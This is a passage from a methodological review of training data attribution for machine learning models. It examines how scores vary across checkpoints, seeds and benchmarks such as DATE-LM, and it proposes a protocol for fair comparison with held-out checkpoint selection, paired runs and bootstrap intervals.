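| 70,000 | −0.174 | 31.6% | 35.2% | 3 of 5 |
| 120,000 | 0.566 | 68.0% | 65.6% | 1 of 5 |
| 140,000 | 0.997 | 97.2% | 96.4% | 0 of 5 |

The last column probably explains most of the pattern. Suppose a model has a single parameter that ends at 10, and an example moves it from 8 to 8.1. The squared distance to 10 falls from 4 to 3.61, a contribution of 0.39. If the reference is instead an earlier checkpoint at 3, the squared distance rises from 25 to 26.01, a contribution of −1.01. The sign changes because the model has already passed the earlier checkpoint, so the same step moves it further away.

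If the ranking reversed completely in every interval after the reference and stayed the same in the others, the average correlations would be −0.6, −0.2, 0.6 and 1. The reported values are all within 0.05 of these. The paper gives no results for single intervals, so the reversal is an inference, but the close match suggests that the large changes come from asking a different question and that noise contributes little.

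The near-perfect agreement at step 140,000 is weaker evidence of stability than it looks. Only 3,000 steps remain and the learning rate has fallen, so the two references are probably close together.

### Changes that repeat across seeds

With the final checkpoint as the reference, the kinds of text that contribute most still change during training. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, literature was more prominent among the high contributors early on, and science and computing were more prominent later. Examples that pushed the model away from its final parameters made up at most about 1% of the sample for most of the first 70,000 steps, but 8 to 10% near the end.

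Whole subject areas followed much the same course across seeds, except in one of the three runs with 410 million parameters, whose training had failed. Nishida and colleagues also varied the initial parameters and the data order separately for a 160-million-parameter model. Changing the data order affected the pattern somewhat more than changing the initial parameters, which hardly affected it.

Results also differed by model size. In the two smallest models, the share of science and computing among the *lowest* contributors rose towards the end of training, but it fell in larger models. The researchers suggest that small models go through the same stages more slowly. If so, two models at step 100,000 may be at different stages.

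The method itself could account for some of the change. The researchers replayed parts of a small model's training to compute the exact contributions. The rank correlation between these and their approximation was 0.59 around step 1,000, 0.81 around step 10,000 and 0.95 around step 100,000. The approximation is likely to be worse early in every run, so agreement between seeds doesn't rule out this kind of error.

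### Data selection at two checkpoints

*DATE-LM*, the language-model benchmark by Jiao, Pan and colleagues, tests data selection from both an early and a later checkpoint in its pretraining task, because the data that help a model most may change as it learns.

Jiao and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on web text and saved it at steps 10,000 and 30,000. From each checkpoint, the test runs as follows:

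1. A method scores one million texts by how useful they should be for LAMBADA, a task in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.
2. The benchmark adds random noise to the scores, to make the selection more varied, and keeps the 100,000 texts with the highest totals. A setting called the temperature controls the amount of noise.
3. The model trains on these texts for 200 steps of 512 texts each, while the learning rate decays.
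4. The benchmark score is the model's average accuracy on seven other tasks, such as science questions.

The short training replaces a full pretraining run and takes about an hour and a half on eight GPUs. The methods include Grad-Sim, which compares gradient directions, and Rep-Sim, which compares the model's internal states. EDU is a classifier that rates how educational a text is. MATES measures how one training step on a text changes the LAMBADA loss. It does this for some texts, then trains a small language model to predict the change for the rest.

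| Method | Accuracy from step 10,000 | Gain over random choice | Accuracy from step 30,000 | Gain over random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATES | 47.76 | 1.03 | 50.13 | 0.30 |
| EDU | 47.73 | 1.00 | 50.63 | 0.80 |
| Grad-Sim | 47.56 | 0.83 | 50.26 | 0.43 |
| Rep-Sim | 47.54 | 0.81 | 50.23 | 0.40 |
| BM25 | 47.49 | 0.76 | 50.26 | 0.43 |
| Random choice | 46.73 | – | 49.83 | – |

MATES ranks first of the five selection methods at step 10,000 but last at step 30,000, while EDU moves from second to first.

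Most of the gaps are too small to interpret. The main results have no error bars, but according to a note to a table of additional results at step 30,000, rerunning a method with another training seed changed its average by at most 0.1 points. At that step, the four methods behind EDU are within 0.13 points of each other. At step 10,000, MATES leads EDU by only 0.03 points.

The results also use each method's best score across four temperatures. If scores at different temperatures fluctuate independently with a standard deviation of 0.05 points, the best of four would be about 0.05 points too high on average. That error is larger than MATES's lead over EDU, although both methods may have benefited from it.

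The shift between MATES and EDU is larger, at 0.53 points, with EDU going from 0.03 behind to 0.50 ahead. Errors of 0.1 in all four averages, each in the least favourable direction, would account for only 0.4 points. But the reruns apparently repeated only the 200 steps after selection. Both checkpoints come from one pretraining run, and another run might not show the same shift.

EDU and BM25 can help locate the cause because each gives the texts the same scores at both checkpoints. Yet BM25's gain over random choice fell from 0.76 to 0.43. If that fall is real, the texts it selects have become less useful to the model compared with random ones. The gains of all five methods shrank, but these drops are not independent evidence because the methods share one random baseline. An unluckily low baseline at step 10,000 would have inflated all the early gains.

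### The leaderboard shows another order

The results differ on DATE-LM's public *Data Attribution Methods Leaderboards*, which rank the methods separately for the two checkpoints by their average over nine tasks instead of seven. At step 10,000, Rep-Sim is first with 46.00, followed by Grad-Sim (45.98), EDU (45.83) and MATES (45.76). At step 30,000, EDU is first with 48.02 and MATES is again fourth with 47.64.

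The two extra tasks are only part of the reason. The leaderboard also lists different accuracies for MATES on most of the original seven tasks. Their average at step 10,000 is 47.51 on the leaderboard and 47.76 in the paper. With the lower figure, MATES would rank fourth in the paper's table too, and EDU would be first at both checkpoints. EDU's lead over MATES would grow from 0.22 to 0.49 points, and seed variation of up to 0.1 per score could account for that change. Neither source explains why the MATES accuracies differ, but the cause might be a different run or temperature.

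To submit a result, a researcher provides the method's name, a link or contact, a file of attribution scores and the results on the tasks. A maintainer reviews the submission before it appears. Jiao and colleagues don't list seeds, error bars or the number of temperatures tried among the requirements, and the DATE-LM boards have no columns for them. Others can use the score file to repeat the selection, but it doesn't show how many other settings the researcher tried.

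### Do the most useful texts really change?

The idea of testing two checkpoints goes back to *MATES* (Yu, Das and Xiong, 2024), which ranked 80,000 texts by influence at several checkpoints. The top text at step 10,000, a biblical story from a blog, ranked 6,376th at step 20,000. A Wikipedia passage about an American football player fell from second at step 20,000 to about 23,000th at step 30,000.

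Selection inflation would also produce large falls like these, because the top text out of 80,000 probably ranks first partly by luck. Measuring the same checkpoint twice would show how much of the fall to expect by chance.

*MATES* tested small models that predict influence scores over many texts. Models trained on scores from one fixed checkpoint had a rank correlation below 0.5 with the measured influence at every checkpoint tested, while models updated during pretraining reached about 0.7 at step 40,000. Selecting data with the fixed models also gave lower accuracy on the final tasks, especially early in pretraining. However, the fixed models had learned from a run on randomly selected data, so they differed from the updated ones in the training run as well as the checkpoint.

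Checkpoint choice doesn't always matter. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) places many experiments in one pretraining run and checks whether the data for one affect the outcome of another. The check gave similar results when repeated from step 1,000,000 of a language model instead of step 100,000. It measures the effects of whole groups of added data, which may be steadier than the ranking of single texts.

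### Grouping scores by data source

In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence is more stable for groups of examples than for single ones. They trained a tabular foundation model, which learns from many small tables how to make predictions on a new one. They trained it on 5,000 synthetic prediction tasks, each with a record of the mechanisms that generated it, such as missing values or a misleading shortcut.

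The researchers computed attribution scores for several variants of the model, which differed in seed or checkpoint. They measured stability as the average rank correlation between pairs of variants, both for individual tasks and after averaging the scores of all tasks that share a mechanism.

| Method | Individual tasks | Grouped by mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.85 | 0.91 |
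| TracIn | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Similarity of internal states | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Grouping helped every method, but only modestly. If the differences between variants were independent from task to task, averaging over hundreds of tasks would remove nearly all of them, unless the mechanisms hardly differed in average influence. Some of the variation may therefore affect all tasks of a mechanism together. This could be a real change in what the model learns from those tasks or an error the tasks share. Readers can't distinguish these possibilities from the published figures, which combine seeds and checkpoints in one number.

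Two stable methods can still disagree. For predictions that relied on the shortcut, TracIn's top 5% contained 1.81 times as many shortcut tasks as a random choice would, and the top 5% from influence functions contained 1.60 times as many. But when Bouadi and colleagues removed highly ranked shortcut tasks and retrained the model, the tasks chosen by influence functions had the larger effect. Removing them lowered the model's score by 0.030 more than removing random shortcut tasks did, compared with 0.023 more for TracIn's choices. Each method may be measuring something repeatable that only partly overlaps with what the other measures.

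### An example's effect depends on when the model sees it

A large language model often sees each text only once, so the position of a text in the training order can affect how much it matters. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, define influence for that situation. They ask how the final loss on a query would change if the model skipped one example at one step and everything else in the run stayed the same. For an example z at step s of a run with T steps, the change is approximately

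η_s ∇L(q; θ_T)ᵀ [(I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1})] ∇L(z; θ_s)

H_k is the Hessian of the loss on the batch at step k. Read from right to left, the formula starts with the change the example made to the parameters, carries it through every later step, and measures its effect on the query.

With a single parameter, each later step multiplies the push by 1 − ηh, as in the earlier example of unrolled differentiation. If ηh is 0.01, a push shrinks to 37% of its size after 100 more steps and to less than 1% after 500. Two identical texts can therefore affect the final model very differently if they appear at different points in training. Influence functions use only the final parameters, so they give both texts the same score.

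How long a text's effect lasts also depends on the data that follow it. If a model sees a text about quantum computing early on and many similar texts afterwards, the loss has higher curvature in the direction the first text moved the parameters, and that text's effect fades faster than it would if no similar texts followed. The later texts would have taught the model the same things anyway.

When Wang, Song and colleagues applied their method to a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, they found that texts from a brief period at the start of training had high influence. Influence was then low for a long stretch and rose gradually towards the end. To test whether this pattern was useful in practice, they selected data only during the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000. The model did almost as well as with selection throughout training, and selection took less than a fifth of the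 computation.

Nishida and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern, with the average contribution highest in the middle of training, around step 40,000. The models, amounts of data and measures all differ. Their measure counts any movement towards the final parameters in full, even if later training would have moved the model there anyway. In the formula above, later training reduces the effect of such movement. Both results can be right, because they concern different questions about the same stage of training.

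A training example can even go from helpful to harmful as training progresses. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, studied a small network that learns the features of animals and plants. It first learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and later dogs from cats. The example "dog" at first helps the network learn about sparrows, since both are animals, but hinders this while the network is learning to tell mammals from birds.

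This network is simple enough for the researchers to derive the reversal mathematically, so it can't be an accident of one run. Retraining without "dog" showed a similar pattern. The researchers also removed examples for short periods only, and the effect was largest when the period matched the predicted peak in influence. These experiments are stronger evidence than agreement between scores, because the researchers changed the training data and measured the result.

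Lee and colleagues saw a similar reversal for brackets and other paired marks in Pythia models. The opening and closing marks had a helpful influence on each other very early in training, but it soon became harmful.

Reversals create a problem for methods that add up scores over checkpoints. If one example scores +5 at one checkpoint and −4 at another, and a different example scores 0.5 at both, each has a total of 1. The total may correctly describe the overall effect, but it doesn't show when each example mattered. Someone who used only the second checkpoint would rank the two examples far apart.

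### A test with two training runs

Repeating the training run separates many of these cases. A researcher trains two models with different seeds, saves both at the same two steps and computes attribution scores at all four checkpoints. Within each run, she subtracts each example's earlier score from its later one, then correlates these changes between the two runs. The subtraction removes any constant difference between the runs in an example's score.

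Suppose the scores of four documents change as follows between steps 10,000 and 30,000:

| Document | Change in run 1 | Change in run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +3 |
| B | +1 | −2 |
| C | −1 | +2 |
| D | −4 | −3 |

The correlation is 0.67. If both runs are equally noisy, it also estimates the share of the variance that repeats, although a real test would need far more than four documents. The rise for A and the fall for D look like effects of the training stage. The changes for B and C reverse between the runs, so they look like noise.

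Results that differ between training runs are noise only if the goal is to describe the average over runs rather than one particular model. A new seed usually changes the data order, so document B may really have mattered at different times in the two runs. Researchers can test this by keeping the data order fixed and changing only the initial parameters.

Real stage effects can also fail to repeat if one run reaches a stage earlier than the other. Comparing checkpoints with the same training loss, as well as the same step, would help detect this. Errors built into a method can also repeat in every run and be mistaken for stage effects. The researcher should draw new random projections for each run so that the runs don't share sampling errors. To check for approximation errors, she needs an intervention such as removing an example for a short period, as Lee and colleagues did.

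The same test would work for benchmark scores. For *DATE-LM*, it would require a second pretraining run, saved at steps 10,000 and 30,000, to see whether EDU again gains on MATES. The repeated Pythia runs that Nishida and colleagues used already provide the checkpoints needed to run the test on single examples.

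## What the cases share and a protocol for fair comparison

Six published cases show how a result can change while the attribution method stays the same:

| Case | What varied | What stayed fixed | Training runs | What the reported uncertainty covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, diffusion models | Epoch of the attributed checkpoint | The run and the retrained models | One attributed model per dataset | Choice of subsets |
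| Wang and colleagues, epoch sweep | Epoch, regularisation and other settings | Remaining settings, at their defaults | 50 retrained models per LDS | Results appear mainly as curves |
| Panda and colleagues, f-INE | Position of two images, random seed | Training data and architecture | Two for the swap, three for Llama | Agreement between seeds |
| Vary and colleagues, retraining noise | Retraining seeds, subsets, ensemble size | Checkpoint rule for each method | 8,000 or 12,000 retrained models per bank | Draws of subsets and retraining seeds |
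| Nautiyal, BehaviorTrace | Seed, draw of responses | Settings and training step | Three | Groups of responses within one draw |
| Nishida and colleagues, Pythia | Reference checkpoint, stage of training | The saved runs | Repeated for some model sizes | Agreement between seeds, for subject areas |

In each case, a second checkpoint, training run or set of retrained models could have changed the published number. The error bars tend to cover only what takes little computation to repeat, such as resampling subsets, and to leave out variation between attributed models, because each additional model takes a full training run.

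These cases have different causes and need different remedies. TRAK's early peak on diffusion models looks like a real trend, which a better rule for choosing checkpoints could use. The differences between seeds in f-INE and BehaviorTrace require more runs. Retraining noise affects the reference outputs, so attributing more models doesn't remove it. The rankings in Pythia probably reverse because the question being asked differs at each checkpoint, so averaging the rankings would hide the separate answers.

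None of the six appears to give benchmark scores for competing methods at the same checkpoints of several runs. The following protocol produces them.

### 1. Name the target quantity

The target determines which differences between runs count as errors, and so which test is suitable. Researchers should also state who would use the method and which checkpoints they would have.

Researchers can then check the highest possible score before deciding what counts as success. Nautiyal includes this check in a published checklist because even a perfect ranking of steps could barely beat chance in one BehaviorTrace test. The check requires no extra training.

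### 2. Fix the checkpoint rule before seeing results

The rule for choosing checkpoints can be to use the final one or a stated average. Writing it down before comparing methods prevents the researcher from choosing a rule that happens to favour one method.

*Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization* (2026) studies how networks handle sequences longer than those they trained on. Its main results use the checkpoint from the last of 40,000 updates. As a sensitivity check, it also reports results for the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss at the training length. Scores on longer sequences never influence the choice of checkpoint.

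Following a rule can mean publishing a lower score. *A discrete generative model of neuronal spiking activity on microelectrode arrays* (2026) compares four training runs, each at the checkpoint with the best validation score. The run already chosen for release had the lowest deployment score, 0.2035, while the best had 0.2065. The researchers kept the run they had already chosen because switching after seeing the test results would have meant selecting on the test.

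The run with 0.2065 also had the highest validation score of the four. The researchers could therefore have legitimately selected it if they had decided in advance to train four models and keep the one with the best validation score.

### 3. Give tuned methods equal tries and report on untouched data

If researchers tune the checkpoint, every method should get the same number of tuning trials, counting trials of all settings, not just epochs. A method without checkpoints can use its trials on other settings. The researchers should then choose settings on one set of runs, subsets and queries and report results on separate ones, because chance variation in any of the three can make a setting look better than it is.

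Suo, Wang and Li (2026), in *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*, measured how much of a gain remains under part of this split. Their classifiers recognise emotions from recordings of brain activity. They saved 80 checkpoints per run and divided the test trials into two pools. They chose the best checkpoint on one pool, scored it on the other, then swapped the pools and averaged the two scores.

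The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from considering 80 checkpoints instead of five. All rows use the same kind of graph network.

| Dataset and design | Change on the pool used to choose | Change on the other pool (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| SEED, training and test in one session | 6.24 | −1.24 (−2.67 to 0.26) |
| SEED, separate sessions | 8.06 | 4.47 (1.79 to 7.25) |
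| SEED-IV, separate sessions | 7.95 | 4.27 (2.00 to 6.53) |
| SEED-V, separate sessions | 9.08 | 2.75 (0.79 to 4.78) |

Between 30% and 55% of the gain carried over to other trials when the sessions were separate, but none did with a single session. A simpler network gave less consistent results, so no fixed discount can replace the split.

Suo and colleagues also chose checkpoints using a third session that supplied neither training nor test trials. Comparing more candidate checkpoints then brought no clear gain on any of the three datasets, so the earlier gains depended on having labels from the session under test. Similarly, an epoch chosen on half of an attribution benchmark may suit the other half but fail on a new dataset. Claiming that an epoch works in general therefore requires a second dataset.

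A researcher with 100 subsets can choose a checkpoint using 50 and report results on the other 50, then swap the halves and average the two results, so that every subset counts toward the reported score. She also needs separate attributed runs for choosing and reporting. Suo and colleagues didn't separate runs in this way, so luck specific to a run could have raised the scores on both pools.

A split can also show that selection did not distort the results. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, the held-out hit rates matched the published ones in every setting, even though the published rates were calculated from all the prompts.

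### 4. Match ensemble size and compute

A fair comparison gives every method the same ensemble size, as Bae, Lin and colleagues did in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, the conference version of the SOURCE paper.

Researchers should count trained models, not ensemble members. One member of what Vary and colleagues call TRAK-20 already combines 20 models, so ten members use 200. *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* (2024) gives the formula for TRAK with any number of models, but avoids this ambiguity by stating that it uses one, trained on the full dataset.

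The stage at which researchers average over models also affects the score. On CIFAR-2, Park and colleagues got an LDS of 0.499 by averaging TRAK's error term and gradient term over models before multiplying them. Averaging after multiplying gave 0.416, and averaging the similarities between gradients at the start gave 0.120.

Methods that use the same number of models can still require different amounts of computation. In their work on efficient ensembles, Deng and colleagues separate training time, attribution time and parameter storage. Reporting all three lets readers judge which method suits them. If one method needs far more time per model, the fairest table compares the methods at both equal ensemble size and equal compute.

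### 5. Test all methods on the same runs

If two methods use the same attributed models and the same retrained models, their scores share some run-to-run variation, and the shared part cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Suppose each method's LDS has a standard deviation of 0.03 between runs, and the two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.8. The paired difference then has a standard deviation of 0.019. With separate runs for each method, the standard deviation of the difference would be 0.042, and each method would need five times as many runs to match the precision of the paired test.

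Pairing removes only the luck that affects both methods equally. In Reveron-Fonseca's comparison of agents with and without memory, evaluation noise explained 25% of the seed-to-seed variation in the paired gap. The rest came from real differences between runs, which repeating the evaluation can't average away.

Training more runs to attribute adds little computation to an LDS evaluation. Training 200 models on half the data takes about as much computation as training 100 on all of it, so five attributed runs add about 5%. Attribution itself may take more, because four checkpoints in each of five runs require 20 attributions per method. TRAK's usual models, which are trained on random halves of the data, must be trained separately, but researchers can still test them against the same retrained models.

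### 6. Resample runs as well as subsets and queries

A bootstrap for the difference between two methods can cover all three sources of chance:

1. Draw attributed runs at random with replacement.
2. Draw subsets in the same way, keeping all the retraining seeds of a subset together.
3. Draw queries.
4. Recompute the difference, using the same draws for both methods.
5. Repeat many times and take the middle 95% of the results.

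If the researchers tuned the checkpoint, they should resample the choosing and reporting runs separately and repeat the choice each time.

Several evaluations of one model don't count as several runs. *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization* tests each checkpoint with a component switched on and off, but doesn't count the two tests as separate seeds. Similarly, Suo and colleagues average all of each participant's results before resampling participants.

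With very few runs, the bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow. An interval based on the t distribution allows for the uncertainty in the estimated spread. For three runs, it extends 2.5 standard deviations of the paired difference on each side of the mean, while resampling the three runs would give about 0.9. Five runs halve the 2.5 to 1.2 and ten reduce it to 0.7, so five is a sensible minimum where training takes little compute. These figures cover only variation between runs, so variation across subsets and queries still has to be accounted for separately.

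### 7. Publish the whole checkpoint curve

Researchers should publish every method's score at every tested checkpoint of every run, so that readers can apply a different rule for choosing checkpoints if they prefer one. They should label three values: the final score, the score at the preselected checkpoint and the best score. The best score may stay in the table if readers can see that the researchers picked it after seeing the results.

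Storage is rarely an obstacle for small models. A ResNet-9 with 4.8 million parameters takes about 19 megabytes, so ten checkpoints from each of five runs need about one gigabyte. For larger models, researchers can publish the attribution scores and retrained outputs instead of the checkpoints. If a run is fully reproducible, they can also repeat it and save more checkpoints. Reveron-Fonseca repeated three pilot runs exactly, saving a checkpoint at every evaluation, and found that the extra saving did not disturb training.

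The records should also show that each run is what the researchers think it is. Nautiyal found that one run had silently resumed from an earlier attempt and mixed checkpoints from both. The run had passed a simple test of whether the model had trained, but a count of its responses and a check for old files exposed the error.

### Averaging instead of choosing

Averaging can remove the need to pick a single checkpoint, but common methods average over different things:

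| Method | What it averages or adds up | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Contributions from checkpoints of one run | Luck specific to the run |
| SOURCE | Gradients and curvature within segments of a run | Luck specific to the run |
| TRAK | Models trained on different random halves of the data | Errors that all the models share |
| Dropout and LoRA ensembles | Variants of one or a few trained models | Luck specific to those models |

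SOURCE divides training into segments and treats the gradients and the curvature as roughly constant within each. Consider one direction in parameter space, with curvature h, average learning rate η and K steps in the segment. Giving an example with average gradient g slightly less weight shifts the parameters by an amount proportional to

(1 − e^(−ηKh)) · g/h

A later segment multiplies this shift by e^(−ηKh), where η, K and h are that segment's own values. Suppose ηK is 100 in both segments and h is the same in both. If h is 1, the first segment produces a shift of g and practically none of it survives the second. If h is 0.001, the shift is 95g and 90% of it survives. Data from an early stage therefore affect the final model mainly in directions where the later loss is nearly flat.

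This lets SOURCE keep training stages separate. Bae and colleagues trained models on one dataset and then on another, and asked which examples from the first dataset affected the final model. SOURCE used one segment per stage. Influence functions and TRAK cannot represent the order of the stages, so the researchers pooled the two datasets for them. With one segment, SOURCE comes close to influence functions with a regularisation strength of 1/(ηK), or 0.01 in the example. Users can therefore choose the regularisation strength based on the length of training, without retraining.

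SOURCE still requires choosing checkpoints and dividing the training run into segments. In most of their tests on fully trained models, Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints in three equal segments, which takes about six times as much computation as influence functions with the same curvature approximation. Averaging the parameters within each segment first reduces this to about three times as much. Anyone who tries several ways of dividing the run should count each one as a separate try.

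Park and colleagues tested the version of TRAK that needs less training because it takes several late checkpoints from each run. With 100 checkpoints in total, the LDS on CIFAR-10 was 0.329 with five runs, 0.350 with ten and 0.355 with 100. Five runs therefore reached 93% of the 100-run score with a twentieth of the training.

They also stopped all 100 runs early. The LDS rose from 0.100 after one epoch to 0.265 after ten and 0.308 after 25. Averaging over 100 models removes much of the attribution noise, so this rise is probably real. It contrasts with TRAK's decline late in diffusion training, which is another reason not to reuse one task's best epoch for another.

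Deng and colleagues reduce the training further with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding small trainable matrices. They trained a music model for ten epochs, then fine-tuned three LoRA variants, each on a random half of the data. TRAK had about the same LDS with this ensemble as with five independent models, but needed 78% less training time, 61% less attribution time and 80% fewer stored parameters. All three variants start from the same trained model, so repeating the procedure from a second one would show how much the result depends on the starting model.

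Averaging over checkpoints can also hide reversals between training stages. To check for this, researchers can measure how well scores correlate between different runs at the same stage, and between different stages of one run. If the first correlation is higher, researchers should average over runs and report each stage separately.

### One table, three reports

The following LDS values are invented. Two methods, V and W, use the same three training runs and the same four checkpoints.

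| Method and seed | Epoch 10 | Epoch 20 | Epoch 30 | Epoch 40 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V, seed 1 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| V, seed 2 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| V, seed 3 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| W, seed 1 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| W, seed 2 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| W, seed 3 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

For held-out selection, the researcher chooses the epoch with the highest mean on two seeds and takes the score at that epoch on the third. She does this three times, so that each seed is held out once. A real test would also use separate subsets and queries for the choice. The means over the three seeds are:

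| Rule | V | W | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best checkpoint of each run | 0.33 | 0.37 | W |
| Final checkpoint | 0.27 | 0.31 | W |
| Held-out selection | 0.33 | 0.30 | V |

V does best at epoch 20 in every run, so choosing its epoch on other runs doesn't lower its score. W does best at epochs 10, 30 and 20 in the three runs. When the researcher chooses W's epoch on two seeds and tests it on the third, she picks epoch 20 twice and epoch 30 once, and never the best epoch for the held-out run. W's score falls from 0.37 to 0.30, a difference of 0.07 that comes from checkpoint selection.

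W's lead at the final checkpoint is legitimate, though. It is 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 on the three seeds, with a 95% interval of about 0.015 to 0.065. Someone who has only the finished model should prefer W.

The case for V is weaker. It leads by 0.02, 0.01 and 0.06 under held-out selection, with a corresponding interval of about −0.04 to 0.10. The interval is approximate because the three choices share runs. A developer with saved checkpoints has some reason to try V at epoch 20, but more runs are needed to establish that it is better.

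A report that mixed the rules could be much more misleading. If it showed W, as the new method, at its best checkpoint (0.37) and V, as a baseline, at its final one (0.27), W would appear to lead by 0.10. W's lead is only 0.04 when both are compared at their final checkpoints.

### When only one large run is affordable

Researchers who can train a large model only once can still follow much of the protocol by naming the target, fixing the final checkpoint in advance, giving all methods equal compute and publishing the curve. *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models* (2026), which trains one model per condition and uses only final checkpoints, shows how to describe such a design. It tests each trained model on 1,500 attempts at simulated robot tasks, in three groups that differ in seed but not in training run, and states that these tests cover variation in starting positions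 and in the evaluation.

A few cheaper repetitions add useful information:

- Repeat the attribution on the final checkpoint with new random projections, to measure the method's own sampling error.
- Compute scores at one or two neighbouring checkpoints, to see whether the highest-ranked examples change.
- If the large run is a pretraining run, repeat only the fine-tuning with several seeds. This covers the variation from fine-tuning but not from pretraining.
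- Train five small models with the same recipe and compare the methods on all of them.

The small models give a rough idea of how large a gap must be to matter. Suppose the paired difference between two methods has a standard deviation of 0.02 across the five small-model runs. If the large model varies as much, a 95% interval around its single result extends about 0.06 in each direction, allowing for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from five runs. A lead of 0.10 would then be fairly convincing, but one of 0.03 would not. The large model may vary by a different amount, though, because larger models can go through the same training stages at different speeds.

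A single run can support a claim about the model studied, for example that one method found more of the planted documents than another. It can also show that a method fails badly in at least one case. It can't establish which of two methods with similar scores would do better on the next training run.
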